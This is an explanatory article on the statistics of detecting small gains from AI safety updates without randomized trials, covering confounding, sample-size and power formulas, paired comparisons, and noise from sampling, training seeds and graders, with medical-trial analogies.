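# Detecting Small Gains from AI Safety Measures Without Randomized Trials

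## The problem: small effects and missing counterfactuals

An incremental safety intervention is a limited change that developers make to an AI model or its safeguards to make a bad outcome modestly less common. A company might retrain a chatbot on extra examples of good behaviour, put a filter between the chatbot and its users, or reword the instructions the chatbot receives before every conversation. Such changes rarely eliminate the problem. The developer hopes to make it a few per cent rarer, or perhaps a fifth rarer, and then has to find out whether that happened.

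Medicine has long faced the same problem. Most health interventions that work bring "modest, incremental benefits", according to a study in the medical journal JAMA, which Medical Xpress reported in *Most large treatment effects of medical interventions come from small studies* (2012). *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, a statistical guide from 1976, describes a new treatment that cuts deaths to a third of their former number as probably unrealistic, and one that cuts them to two thirds as more realistic and still of great medical importance. Doctors came to rely on randomized trials, in which chance decides who receives the treatment, to detect effects of that size. AI developers often have no such trial, only benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), records of past usage, and figures from before the change, and it is hard to know when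 these are good enough.

As a hypothetical running example, suppose an update lowers the share of undesired responses, however the developer defines them, from 1.0% to 0.8%. The absolute reduction is 0.2 percentage points, or one fewer undesired response in every 500. The relative reduction is 20%, and the ratio of the old rate to the new is 1.25. The same relative reduction can correspond to very different absolute reductions. For a service that produces ten million responses a day, this update removes 20,000 undesired responses daily, while an update that lowered the rate from 0.010% to 0.008% would remove 200.

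### What would have happened otherwise

Claiming that the update lowered the rate means comparing what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same cases under the old version. Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, wrote this comparison down for a single unit *u*, which might be a patient, a classroom or a conversation. If *t* is the treatment, *c* is the alternative and *Y* is whatever the researcher measures afterwards, the effect is *Y*(*u*, *t*) − *Y*(*u*, *c*). An effect is therefore always relative to some alternative, which for the update could be the old version or another update.

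Nobody can observe the same unit's outcome both with and without a treatment. Holland called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme can't also spend that year on the standard one, so their result on the standard one is never observed.

There are two ways around the problem, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can fully test. What Holland called the scientific solution assumes that a unit is stable enough for an earlier observation to stand in for the missing one. A person who flicks a light switch relies on this assumption to conclude that the switch turned on the light, since the room was dark a second ago and would presumably have stayed dark. The assumption fails if the light has been flickering all evening. The statistical solution estimates an average effect, rather than the effect on a single unit,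 by exposing some units to *t* and others to *c* and comparing the two groups. This works if the groups would have fared alike under the same treatment, which random assignment makes plausible.

When the update isn't assigned at random, the groups that do and don't get it may differ from the start. Holland showed that, if the treatment shifts every unit by the same amount, the observed difference between the groups is the true effect plus the difference they would have shown without treatment. The second part is bias, which usually arises from confounding, in which some factor differs between the groups and also affects the outcome.

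In the running example, a small difference between user groups is enough to mislead the developer. Suppose the developer gives the update to business customers first and compares them with everyone else, who is still on the old version. Business customers ask more routine questions, and even on the old version only 0.8% of the responses they received would have been undesired, compared with 1.0% for other users. An update that did nothing would then appear to cut the rate by the full 20%. The comparison can also hide a real effect. If the update had gone first to a riskier group with an old rate of 1.25%, a real 20% cut would have brought that group down to 1.0%, the same as everyone else, and the developer would have concluded that the update was useless.

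Unlike bias, random error shrinks as data accumulate. It comes from chance variation in which conversations took place and which words the model sampled, and quadrupling the number of responses halves it. A developer with enough logs can make it as small as needed, although detecting a small gain takes a great many responses. The 0.2-point gap between business customers and the rest, however, is still 0.2 points after a billion responses, and the extra data only make the wrong answer look precise.

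### Three outcomes that one percentage can describe

A claim that an update "cut undesired responses by a fifth" can refer to three quantities. The first is how the model responds to fixed inputs, which evaluators measure by giving the old and new versions the same questions and comparing the answers. The second is how the system behaves in ordinary use, with filters and instructions in place and people typing whatever they choose. The third is harm to people, such as someone taking the wrong dose of a medicine because of an answer.

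Weidinger and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, similarly separated evaluations of capability, human interaction and systemic impact, with each layer adding context that bears on whether a capability leads to harm. These layers correspond closely but not exactly to the three outcomes here, since harm to an individual can already show up in the second layer and the third extends to effects on whole institutions. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a later paper on disagreement among human annotators, restated the scheme and described tests of the model alone as early indicators of harm but insufficient evidence of it.

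The three outcomes also differ in how near anyone can get to the counterfactual, and for incremental changes this matters a good deal.

An evaluator can come very close to observing the counterfactual when the input is fixed. Asking a question doesn't change a model whose internal parameters are fixed, and the old version can be kept in its original state and asked the same question again, whereas a patient who has taken one drug is never quite the same for the next. The model's own randomness is still a problem, because language models build a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time and usually draw each token at random from a weighted list of candidates. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis et al., 2025) points out that two identical copies of a model can therefore give a right and a wrong answer to the same question.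 It proposes running both models from the same random seed, so that their draws use the same noise. The two runs can then count as two possible worlds that differ only in the model, and the evaluator can attribute a difference in score to the model rather than to luck.

This comes close to observing the counterfactual but does not quite do so. The basic method assumes that the two models share a vocabulary, and the evaluator must control how they sample tokens. But the remaining gap is small compared with any that a clinical researcher faces.

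In ordinary use, people change their inputs in response to the system. Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how much this can matter. In December 2023 they randomly assigned 1,893 participants to versions of an image generator and asked each to reproduce a target picture in at least ten attempts. People using DALL-E 3 came closer to the target than those using its predecessor, DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a scale of image similarity. When the researchers ran the instructions written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3, the gain was 0.0084, about half as large. The rest came from the users, who had noticed what the new model could do and wrote instructions that were on average 24% longer.

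A test on fixed inputs would have missed that second half. The researchers could measure it because they assigned models at random, which let them use the prompts of people with the new model to estimate what the others would have typed with it. Copying pictures is not a safety task, and the even split between model and user may not hold elsewhere. But users adapt to other model changes too, and after a safety update their adaptation could easily work against the developer. A user blocked by a new filter may rephrase the request until it goes through. Others may learn that the model refuses certain topics and stop asking, which lowers the rate of undesired responses in the logs whether or not the model has improved. A comparison on old inputs would miss both changes in behavior.

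Harm to people is even further removed, because it depends on whether the reader believes the answer and acts on it, what else they have read, and whether a friend or a pharmacist steps in. Other conditions may also change between the last month of the old version and the first month of the new one. A rival may release a product that draws away the riskiest users, or a new kind of fraud may spread. Nobody can rerun the same month with the other model to see what would have happened.

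### Effects large enough to need no trial

Some treatments are so effective that nobody asks for a trial. Safety updates would be easier to evaluate if their effects were as obvious. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, published in the medical journal BMJ, Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007) tried to specify when a treatment needs no trial. One of their historical cases is the sulphonamides, a group of early antibacterial drugs. When doctors first gave them to women with severe infections after childbirth, so many more survived than doctors expected from past experience that the benefit was hard to dispute. The drugs had no such dramatic effect in other conditions, where doctors needed controlled trials to tell a moderate benefit from none.

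In this argument, the effect of treatment is the signal and the natural course of the condition is the noise. A condition that never changes by itself produces little noise, so a sudden improvement after treatment stands out. Glasziou and colleagues ranked conditions by how predictable they are without treatment, from stable ones, such as a birthmark, to "probabilistic" ones, such as a stroke, which may or may not occur. They measured the signal against the noise with a rate ratio, which is the rate of progress during treatment divided by the rate without it.

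Their most extreme example is a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out within ten seconds. If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 earlier ten-second periods. The rate of removal was one in one period during treatment and zero in 720 before it. They round the zero up to half a removal to avoid dividing by zero, which makes the ratio of the two rates 1 ÷ (0.5/720), or 1,440. The chance that the bead came loose in that period by coincidence is 1 in 720. A single success may be remembered only because it worked, so they also looked for a series of cases, and found one in which the technique succeeded in 15 of 19 children.

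The other example is closer to an update that changes a percentage. In fundoplication, surgeons wrap the top of the stomach around the gullet to stop acid from rising. In an early series, 95% of patients had abnormal measurements before the operation and 5% afterwards, a ratio of about 20. Heartburn fluctuates much more than the symptoms of a lodged bead, but the change is too big for fluctuations to explain. Glasziou and colleagues added that randomized trials are still needed to tell whether the operation works better than drugs or other operations. Comparing a new version of a model with the old one is a similar problem, because both behave acceptably most of the time and the developer wants to know which is slightly better.

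They used such cases to propose a rule of thumb that the probability of the treated and untreated results coming from the same population should be below 0.01 and the rate ratio should exceed ten. They based the second threshold on simulations in which only implausibly strong confounding could produce ratios beyond five to ten, and on a study that compared control groups from different centres of the same trials and found modest confounding to be common and extreme confounding unlikely. They acknowledged that any such threshold is a matter of judgment.

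The running example has a ratio of 1.25 and belongs to the least predictable class of cases, in which a bad event may or may not occur. It can meet the first condition, which concerns random error, because a developer with enough responses can push the probability below 0.01. More data do not help with the second condition, which guards against bias. To meet it, the update would have to reduce the undesired share from 1.0% to below 0.1%. The article also mentions two well-known failures, hormone replacement therapy and β carotene, in which nonrandomized evidence badly misled doctors even though the ratios were around 2, a much stronger signal than 1.25.

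Regulators do sometimes accept non-randomized evidence for effects below this threshold. *US Food and Drug Administration Approvals of Drugs and Devices* (Razavi, Glasziou and colleagues, 2019) examined 677 applications under two special programmes of the American regulator and found 68 that it had approved on non-randomized evidence. Only nine of the 68 showed a relative risk of ten or more, and the study found no clear threshold above which the agency stopped asking for trials. Still, effects were larger where the agency did not want further randomized trials, with a pooled odds ratio (nearly equal to the rate ratio when events are rare) of 6.30, compared with 2.46 where it did. An approval shows that the regulator accepted the evidence, not that the benefit was real. Even where the agency wanted more trials, the pooled effect was well above 1.25.

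A large ratio can also mislead. *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, the JAMA study behind the remark about modest benefits, found that 90% of the very large effects reported in first trials shrank when later analyses added other trials. Their median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. Most large effects came from small studies, where chance affects results more. A developer who sees a very large improvement on a few dozen test questions has reason to expect the gain to shrink somewhat with more testing.

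The effect in the running example is too small to be convincing by its size alone, so the evidence depends on how the developer makes the comparison. Fixed inputs allow a fair comparison because both versions receive the same questions, so differences between groups of users cannot affect the result. For ordinary use and for harm, the developer must either assign the update at random or argue that the groups or periods being compared would have had almost the same rate without it. That argument must be rigorous and state how much hidden bias it allows for, because a baseline difference of 0.2 percentage points is as large as the whole effect.

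## How many observations a small gain needs

Random error remains even when both versions answer the same questions. In the running example, the old version would fail ten times on average in 1,000 inputs and the new one eight, but such counts routinely vary by three in either direction by chance. Before testing, the developer should calculate how many inputs are needed to distinguish a gap of 0.2 percentage points from that variation.

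### Separate inputs for each version

By convention, researchers call a difference significant if a difference at least that large, in either direction, would occur less than 5% of the time when the change has no effect (a two-sided 5% test). They also usually aim for 80% power, which means the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size if it exists.

Suppose the old version answers *n* inputs and the new version answers *n* different ones, with true failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂. The standard error is the typical distance between the observed difference and the true one:

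standard error = √( [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / *n* )

The observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly 1.96 standard errors would clear that line only half the time, because chance pushes the observed value below it as often as above. To clear it 80% of the time, the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting *p*₁ − *p*₂ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

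*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared, before rounding. For a fall from 1.0% to 0.8%, the bracket is 0.0178 and the denominator is 0.000004, so the developer needs about 35,000 inputs per version, or 70,000 responses.

Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the required sample. Rarer failures also require larger samples, so detecting the same 20% reduction from a starting rate of 0.010% takes about 3.5 million inputs per version. Solving the formula for the difference instead of for *n* gives the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest difference that a test of a given size can detect with the chosen power. The test can still detect smaller effects, but less often.

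Statisticians have used such calculations for decades, but AI developers mostly reported scores alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, gathers the standard methods into one set of formulas for language models. The formulas cover error bars, paired comparisons, related questions, repeated answers and sample size. Most later work extends or corrects this paper. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows where Miller's error bars fail on small tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards agency NIST, proposes statistical models that separate the sources of variation in a score and estimate how hard each question is.

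### The same inputs for both versions

A paired comparison runs both versions on the same inputs and compares their results on each one. Only inputs that one version passes and the other fails help show which version is better, as *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains in an audit of systems that answer questions about videos. Two of its comparisons used the same number of questions and showed gains of 3.0 and 3.5 points. The 3.0-point gain was stronger evidence because the two systems in that comparison disagreed on far fewer questions.

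Let *b* be the share of inputs that the update repairs and *c* the share that it breaks. The improvement is *b* − *c*. Each input counts as +1, −1 or 0, so the variance per input is *b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)², and the same reasoning as before gives

*N* = 7.85 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)²

If the update repairs 0.4% of inputs and breaks 0.2%, the rate still falls from 1.0% to 0.8%, but the developer needs only about 11,800 inputs. Both versions answer each input, so the comparison takes about 23,600 responses instead of 70,000. The result then depends on about 71 changed verdicts, roughly 47 repairs and 24 breakages.

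Pairing saves this much only because the two versions mostly fail on the same inputs. In this example, 0.6% of inputs defeat both, which is more than half of the old version's failures and three quarters of the new one's. If the two versions failed independently, almost no input would defeat both, about 1.8% of verdicts would change, and the formula would again give 35,000. If an update repaired 0.2% of inputs and broke nothing, the test would need only about 4,000 inputs. Rewording an instruction probably leaves most of the same inputs failing, while a full retraining may change which ones fail, so the developer should estimate *b* and *c* from a pilot run before setting the size of the test.

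Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the saving in 40 comparisons among five open models on four benchmarks. Pairing cut the required number of questions by a median factor of 2.15. Two versions of one model may well give more similar results than these models did, which would increase the saving. (Kotawala credits the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula assumes pairing.) The paper also warns of an easy mistake with standard power calculators. In one example, the test needed 1,028 questions, but with three of five calculators a user would get 515, about half, by taking the figure for separate samples and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two models' results.

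### Counting incidents instead of inputs

When failures are rare, precision depends almost entirely on the number of incidents rather than the number of responses. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a multilingual safety evaluation, collected 2,691 usable responses from one model, and its main automated judge labelled five of them unsafe. Five incidents are compatible with a true rate from about 0.06% to 0.43%, a sevenfold range.

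The sample-size formula is simpler for counts. If incidents occur independently, the variance of a count roughly equals the count. Suppose the developer expects *E* incidents under the old version and 0.8*E* under the new, over the same number of responses. The difference, 0.2*E*, must again equal 2.80 standard errors, and the standard error is √(1.8*E*). Solving gives *E* = 7.85 × 1.8 / 0.04, or about 354 incidents before the update and 283 after. The table applies the same calculation to other reductions. Its input numbers are for separate samples and a starting rate of 1.0%, while its incident numbers hold for any low rate.

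| Reduction | New rate | Inputs per version | Incidents before | Incidents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50% | 4,670 | 48 | 24 |
| 20% | 0.80% | 35,000 | 354 | 283 |
| 10% | 0.90% | 148,000 | 1,490 | 1,340 |
| 5% | 0.95% | 606,000 | 6,120 | 5,820 |

A service that produces ten million responses a day, 1% of them undesired, would record 354 incidents in about five minutes if every response were checked. But if users report ten cases of serious harm a month, the developer would have to run each version for almost three years to detect a 20% reduction, and few models stay in service that long.

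### Related questions and repeated answers

These figures hold only if the observations are independent. Test authors often write a few templates and then vary the wording, so a model that fails one variant tends to fail others from the same template. In usage logs, one persistent user can cause dozens of incidents. The usual correction is to multiply the required sample size by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of items in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With ten variants per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the paired test in the running example needs 22,400 inputs instead of 11,800.

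The correction can be much larger. Miller recalculated the error bar for an Anthropic model's score on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, and found the correct one three times as wide as the naive one. A test with a ninth as many questions, all independent, would give an error bar that wide.

The number of questions needed to compare two versions depends on whether the *differences* between them cluster. Kotawala examined two neighbouring models on a leaderboard, with scores 6.6 points apart. If the questions were treated as independent, 432 would have been enough to detect that gap. Adjusting for the 14 subjects that the questions came from raised the number to 13,621, because a few subjects accounted for most of the gap. A safety update can easily produce the same pattern. If retraining helps mainly with questions about medicines, the number of those questions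 limits the evidence, however many others the test contains.

How much it helps to ask each question several times depends on where the failures come from. If every input had the same 1% chance of failure, a second answer to an old input would be worth as much as an answer to a new one, but if 1% of inputs failed every time and the rest never did, second answers would add no information. Real tests lie somewhere in between. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which evaluators can measure by rerunning the model on the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions and which rerunning does not reduce.

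Miller's sample-size formula keeps the two apart:

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² × (ω² + σ<sub>A</sub>²/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub>²/*K*<sub>B</sub>) / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect, and the two *z* terms are the 1.96 and 0.84 from above. The variance ω² describes how much the true gap between the models varies from question to question. Each σ² is the randomness in one model's answers, and each *K* is the number of answers per question, so extra answers shrink only the σ² terms. In one worked example with 198 questions and assumed variances, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Even infinitely many answers would leave it near 6.6. Miller adds that setting the model to its least random mode is no substitute for extra answers, because it changes the behaviour under study and can increase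 the variation between questions.

Safety verdicts vary from one answer to the next, even for the same prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single responses from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same prompt. A single response agreed with that majority 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three agreed 95% of the time. In a paired comparison, verdicts that flip by chance add changes in both directions, which reduces the advantage of pairing. Averaging several answers per input restores some of that advantage. Training runs and graders also add noise, which extra answers only partly remove.

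The average for each question should then count as one observation. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI systems that edit code, ran 36 tasks 13 times each to collect 468 pairs of results per model. It reports design effects between 2.4 and 12.4. With a design effect of 12.4, the 468 pairs carry about as much information as 38 independent ones, which is only slightly more than the number of tasks.

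*Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety layer that guides a chatbot's replies to people at risk of harming themselves or others. Most of the researchers work for the company Sword Health. Five psychologists rated simulated conversations, and the analysis allowed for this kind of dependence by accounting for repeated ratings of the same conversation and differences between raters. For one chatbot, the layer raised the estimated share of appropriate responses from 62.9% to 88.5%, a gain with a 95% interval of 7.2 to 50.0 points. That gain was large enough to detect despite the wide interval, but a study with this little precision could not detect a change of one point, let alone 0.2.

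### When the test set is small

The formulas so far rely on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many observations approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer and colleagues tested the resulting error bars on small tests by simulating thousands of evaluations with known success rates. With 100 questions, error bars meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every question right, or every question wrong, the usual error bar has zero width, as if the result were certain.

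Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates evenly from 0% to 100%, so most were far from 1%. The approximation is less accurate at low failure rates. With 500 questions and a true failure rate of 1.0%, a direct calculation shows that the standard 95% interval contains the true rate about 87% of the time. Its accuracy depends on the expected number of failures, which is only five here. Bowyer and colleagues set no hard cut-off below which the usual method is wrong, but they recommend alternatives that work at any sample size. One is the Wilson interval, which contains the true rates that would make the observed count unsurprising. Bayesian intervals also performed well, including in paired comparisons, where the standard methods did badly on small tests.

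An exact test can also be applied to changed verdicts. It treats each change as a coin toss between repair and breakage. By chance alone, five changes would all go the same way 6.25% of the time, and six would do so 3.1% of the time. A result therefore needs at least six changes in the same direction to be significant at the 5% level. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), a study of AI agents, applied this test to its own evaluation of 60 tasks. Six tasks are 10% of 60, so an observed gain of less than ten percentage points could not have reached significance. For a true improvement of three points, the test's power was 0.9%.

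### What existing safety tests can detect

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied power calculations to eight widely used safety test suites. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company that may have a commercial interest in more testing. However, the arithmetic is easy to check, because Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the harm rates.

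Kaur asked how often each suite would detect an update that halved a harm rate of 1%, a much bigger improvement than the one in the running example. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, with 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench, with 2,100. HarmBench (400 prompts) and AdvBench (520), two of the best-known collections of harmful requests, reached 18.7% and 22.6%. To reach 80% power, a suite would need 3,679 prompts per version in a one-sided test, which checks only for an improvement, or 4,670 in a two-sided test.

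The formula for separate samples reproduces both sample sizes. But the percentages are for a one-sided test, and they fall to between about 10% and 47% under the two-sided standard. In the running example, even the largest suite, with 2,100 prompts, gives a power of only about 10%.

Three features of the audit limit its conclusions. First, the suites measure different things, so the audit doesn't rank them. XSTest checks whether a model refuses harmless requests, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. Second, the results depend heavily on the harm rate, and at 8% half of the suites had enough power. Third, Kaur treats the two versions as if they had answered separate prompts, which is pessimistic because anyone who runs both on the same suite can compare them prompt by prompt. If an update repaired half of the failures and broke nothing, about 1,600 prompts would suffice,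 and the largest suite would have enough power. The running example would require about 4,000 prompts even with the most favourable pairing.

A test suite too small to compare two versions may still put a useful limit on one version's failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if no test fails, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For AdvBench's 520 prompts, that limit would be roughly 0.6%.

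This bound does not help much in telling two similar versions apart. If both versions in the running example face 300 prompts, the old one has a 5% chance of passing them all and the new one has a 9% chance, so a clean result is only weak evidence that the new version is better. The evidence is even weaker for rarer harms. Kaur calculates that a model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get through AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time.

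The report of the result must also state what *n* counts. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The evaluators sampled five responses to each prompt, so four in 328 is the share of prompts that drew such a response. Readers cannot work out from the report what share of the 1,640 responses was harmful, which is the rate users would experience.

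### Exaggerated effects and false positives

When an underpowered test gives a significant result, the estimated gain is almost certainly too large. With 2,100 separate inputs per version, the standard error in the running example is 0.29 percentage points, so an observed difference must exceed 0.57 points to be significant. The true difference is 0.2 points, so every significant improvement is at least 2.8 times the true gain, and about 3.5 times on average. Roughly one significant result in 25 would make the better version look worse. With 35,000 inputs per version, significant results overstate the gain by only about an eighth on average.

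This selection is one reason the very large treatment effects in small medical trials shrank when researchers added more data. The same selection occurs in AI research. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites 2020 work by Card and colleagues as strong evidence of low power and exaggerated effects in GLUE, a collection of language tests. A nonsignificant result from a small test is also weak evidence that the update does nothing, because the test would usually miss a real gain.

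Safety teams usually test more than one idea. Suppose a team tries 20 techniques, none of which works. At the 5% level, the probability that at least one shows a significant difference is 64%, and the probability that at least one shows a significant *improvement* is 40%. If the team publishes only the best result, readers can't tell that it came from 20 attempts.

Low power increases the share of apparent improvements that are false. Suppose a team tests 100 techniques, of which ten cut failures from 1.0% to 0.8% and 90 do nothing. Tests with 80% power would detect about eight of the ten, along with about two false improvements among the other 90. With only 2,100 separate inputs per version, the tests would detect about one of the ten and still produce about two false improvements. About two thirds of the apparent improvements would then be false, even though the team used the same 5% significance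 threshold throughout.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. Both require more data. Kotawala calculates that correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required sample by 2.11. For 20 techniques the factor is about 1.9, which raises the paired requirement in the running example from 11,800 inputs to about 22,400. *SafeStart* (2026), a study of how a cost-saving change affects refusals of harmful requests, applies Holm's correction to its 21 main tests and labels nearly all the others exploratory.

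Checking the same test repeatedly raises the false-positive rate in the same way. If a developer checks the logs every morning and stops as soon as the difference is significant, each check adds another chance of a false positive. Some significance thresholds stay valid however often the developer checks, but in Kotawala's analysis of a benchmark with about 12,000 questions, using one roughly doubled the number of questions needed.

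## Noise from the model, the training run and the grader

The sample sizes so far account for chance in which questions a test contains and which answers the model gives. A measured difference between two versions also depends on chance events during training and on mistakes by the grader, the person or program that labels each response as acceptable or undesired. According to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of existing methods, evaluators often ignore this and treat language models as if they always produced the same output.

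Suppose a developer trains *S* models with each of two recipes, asks every model the same *n* questions *K* times and grades each answer once. The variance of the measured difference between the recipes is then roughly

variance = *Q*/*n* + *T*/*S* + (*R* + *G*)/(*nKS*)

where *Q* and *R* stand for variation between questions and randomness in the answers, as in Miller's formula. The new terms are *T*, which describes how much the true gap varies from one pair of training runs to the next, and *G*, the random errors in grading. More questions shrink every term except *T*/*S*.

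*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* explains why a longer test reduces noise from sampling but not from the training seed. When a model samples its answers, it makes separate random draws for each question, so lucky and unlucky draws cancel out over a long test. A training seed is a number that sets the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, and it can affect the answers to all questions together. If one seed happens to produce a slightly more permissive model, a longer test only measures that permissiveness more precisely.

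In the running example, suppose that the rate of undesired responses has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points across training runs that differ only in their seed. With one run of each recipe, the difference between the two rates then has a standard deviation of 0.14 points, however many questions the test contains. A new recipe with no real effect would appear to cut the rate by 0.2 points or more about 8% of the time. To detect a real cut of 0.2 points with 80% power, the developer would need about six runs of each recipe, even with unlimited questions.

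### One trained model or the whole technique

A developer who wants to release one particular model can ignore the training term. The model already exists, and its users benefit whether its low failure rate comes from the technique or from a lucky seed. The claim that *this model* is safer than the old one therefore needs only enough questions and answers. (If a team trains five models and releases the best scorer, it should test that model again on new questions, because luck probably contributed to its score.)

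The claim that *the technique* makes models safer is about future training runs. A company relies on this claim when it publishes the technique or plans to use it on the next model. Supporting the claim requires several training runs with the new recipe and several with the old one. An update that only rewords an instruction involves no training, so it adds no noise from the training run, but a filter that is itself a trained model does.

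The effect of the random seed on safety varies a lot. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning with different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, although random sampling of the answers contributed to the gap. Fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially with every seed, so the main finding did not depend on the choice of seed. An effect of one or two points could have appeared or disappeared depending on the seed.

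*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three safety-training recipes at up to 12 stages of training. The share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe response differed between seeds by up to 2.3 percentage points, and the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model refused differed by up to 8.0 points. Each figure is the largest of 35 differences, so the typical difference was smaller. Even a tenth of the 8.0-point difference would be four times the gain in the running example.

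Outside safety, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, on a 1,000-item benchmark, seeds caused about twice as much variation as the choice of questions. The project had been reporting differences between recipes without checking how much a single recipe's results varied across seeds.

Some of the apparent disagreement between seeds is noise in the evaluation. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted training problems by difficulty, based on how often a model solved them, and models trained with different seeds produced different lists. Two evaluations of a single trained model also produced different lists, which differed 74% to 81% as much as the lists from different seeds. Sampling noise is large for individual problems. Averaging over a whole test removes most of it, but does not remove any shift that a seed causes across all the questions.

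*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* checked for such shifts by comparing pairs of models that differed only in their seed. If seeds added nothing beyond ordinary noise, about 5% of the pairs should differ significantly at the 5% level. More than 5% did on nq, a test of factual questions, and fewer than 5% did on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. A developer therefore can't use an estimate of seed variation from another benchmark.

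*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods that make a model less likely to refuse harmless requests. It trains five models with each method, using the same five seeds. To test whether the methods differ significantly, it uses a hierarchical bootstrap, which repeatedly draws seeds at random from the five, with repeats allowed, and then draws prompts within each chosen seed. This shows how much the result depends on the choice of seeds and prompts. Drawing only prompts would have treated the five models trained with each method as the only ones that method could produce. The significance test is still rough, because five seeds are few for estimating how much results vary between seeds.

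### An unchanged model as a control

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model appears to change when nobody has trained it. They were studying self-training, in which a language model learns from its own answers, and wanted to know which mathematics problems the model learned to solve and which it could no longer solve. They evaluated trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and repeated the whole evaluation on an untouched copy. Any gain or loss in this frozen control had to come from the measurement.

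The researchers first collected one answer per problem, with the model at its least random setting. They evaluated the same frozen model twice on 200 problems, and nine answers changed from correct to wrong while six changed from wrong to correct. If the second evaluation had been of a trained model, a reader would have concluded that training made the model lose three abilities for every two it gained.

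Most of these changes came from batching. Companies that host models process many requests together, and the size of the batch can change how the hardware rounds intermediate results. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. When Xu and colleagues tested this explanation with repeated runs, verdicts changed on 16 of the 200 problems with 64 requests in progress at once, and on four (2%) with one request at a time. The remaining changes may come from other customers' requests on the same servers, which a user cannot control.

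Refusals vary in the same way. In *The Instability of Safety*, between 5% and 12% of prompts, depending on the model, drew both refusals and compliant answers over five runs in the least random mode. For one model, the grader alone caused the instability in at least nine of the 81 unstable prompts. Borderline requests are probably less common in ordinary usage than in such a test. But the update in the running example changes only 0.6% of verdicts, so spontaneous changes could outnumber the real ones even at a much lower rate.

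Xu and colleagues replaced the single answer per problem with 128 sampled answers. They counted a problem as gained or lost only if the share of correct answers crossed the band between 41% and 59%, so that small fluctuations around 50% did not count. On the same 200 problems, the frozen model showed one loss and no gains. On a larger set of 1,163 problems of middling difficulty, apparent changes in the frozen model fell from 18.9% of problems to 0.8%.

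A single comparison with a frozen model can also mislead. One of the study's measures took the problems that the original model never solved in 128 attempts and calculated the share that the trained model solved at least once. The frozen model "learned" seven of 25 such problems. It had answered each of the seven correctly exactly once, so requiring two correct answers removed the error in that comparison. But when the researchers compared all 11 of their evaluations of the untrained model with one another, the stricter measure still averaged 5.8%. One of the self-training methods had scored 4.8%, which was no better than the untrained model.

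The average for the frozen model took about nine evaluations to settle. The study needed no extra runs for this, because every experiment began with a fresh evaluation of the same untrained model. Safety teams that keep their baseline runs can use them the same way. In the running example, the developer could evaluate the old version several times and see how often two runs differ by 0.2 points.

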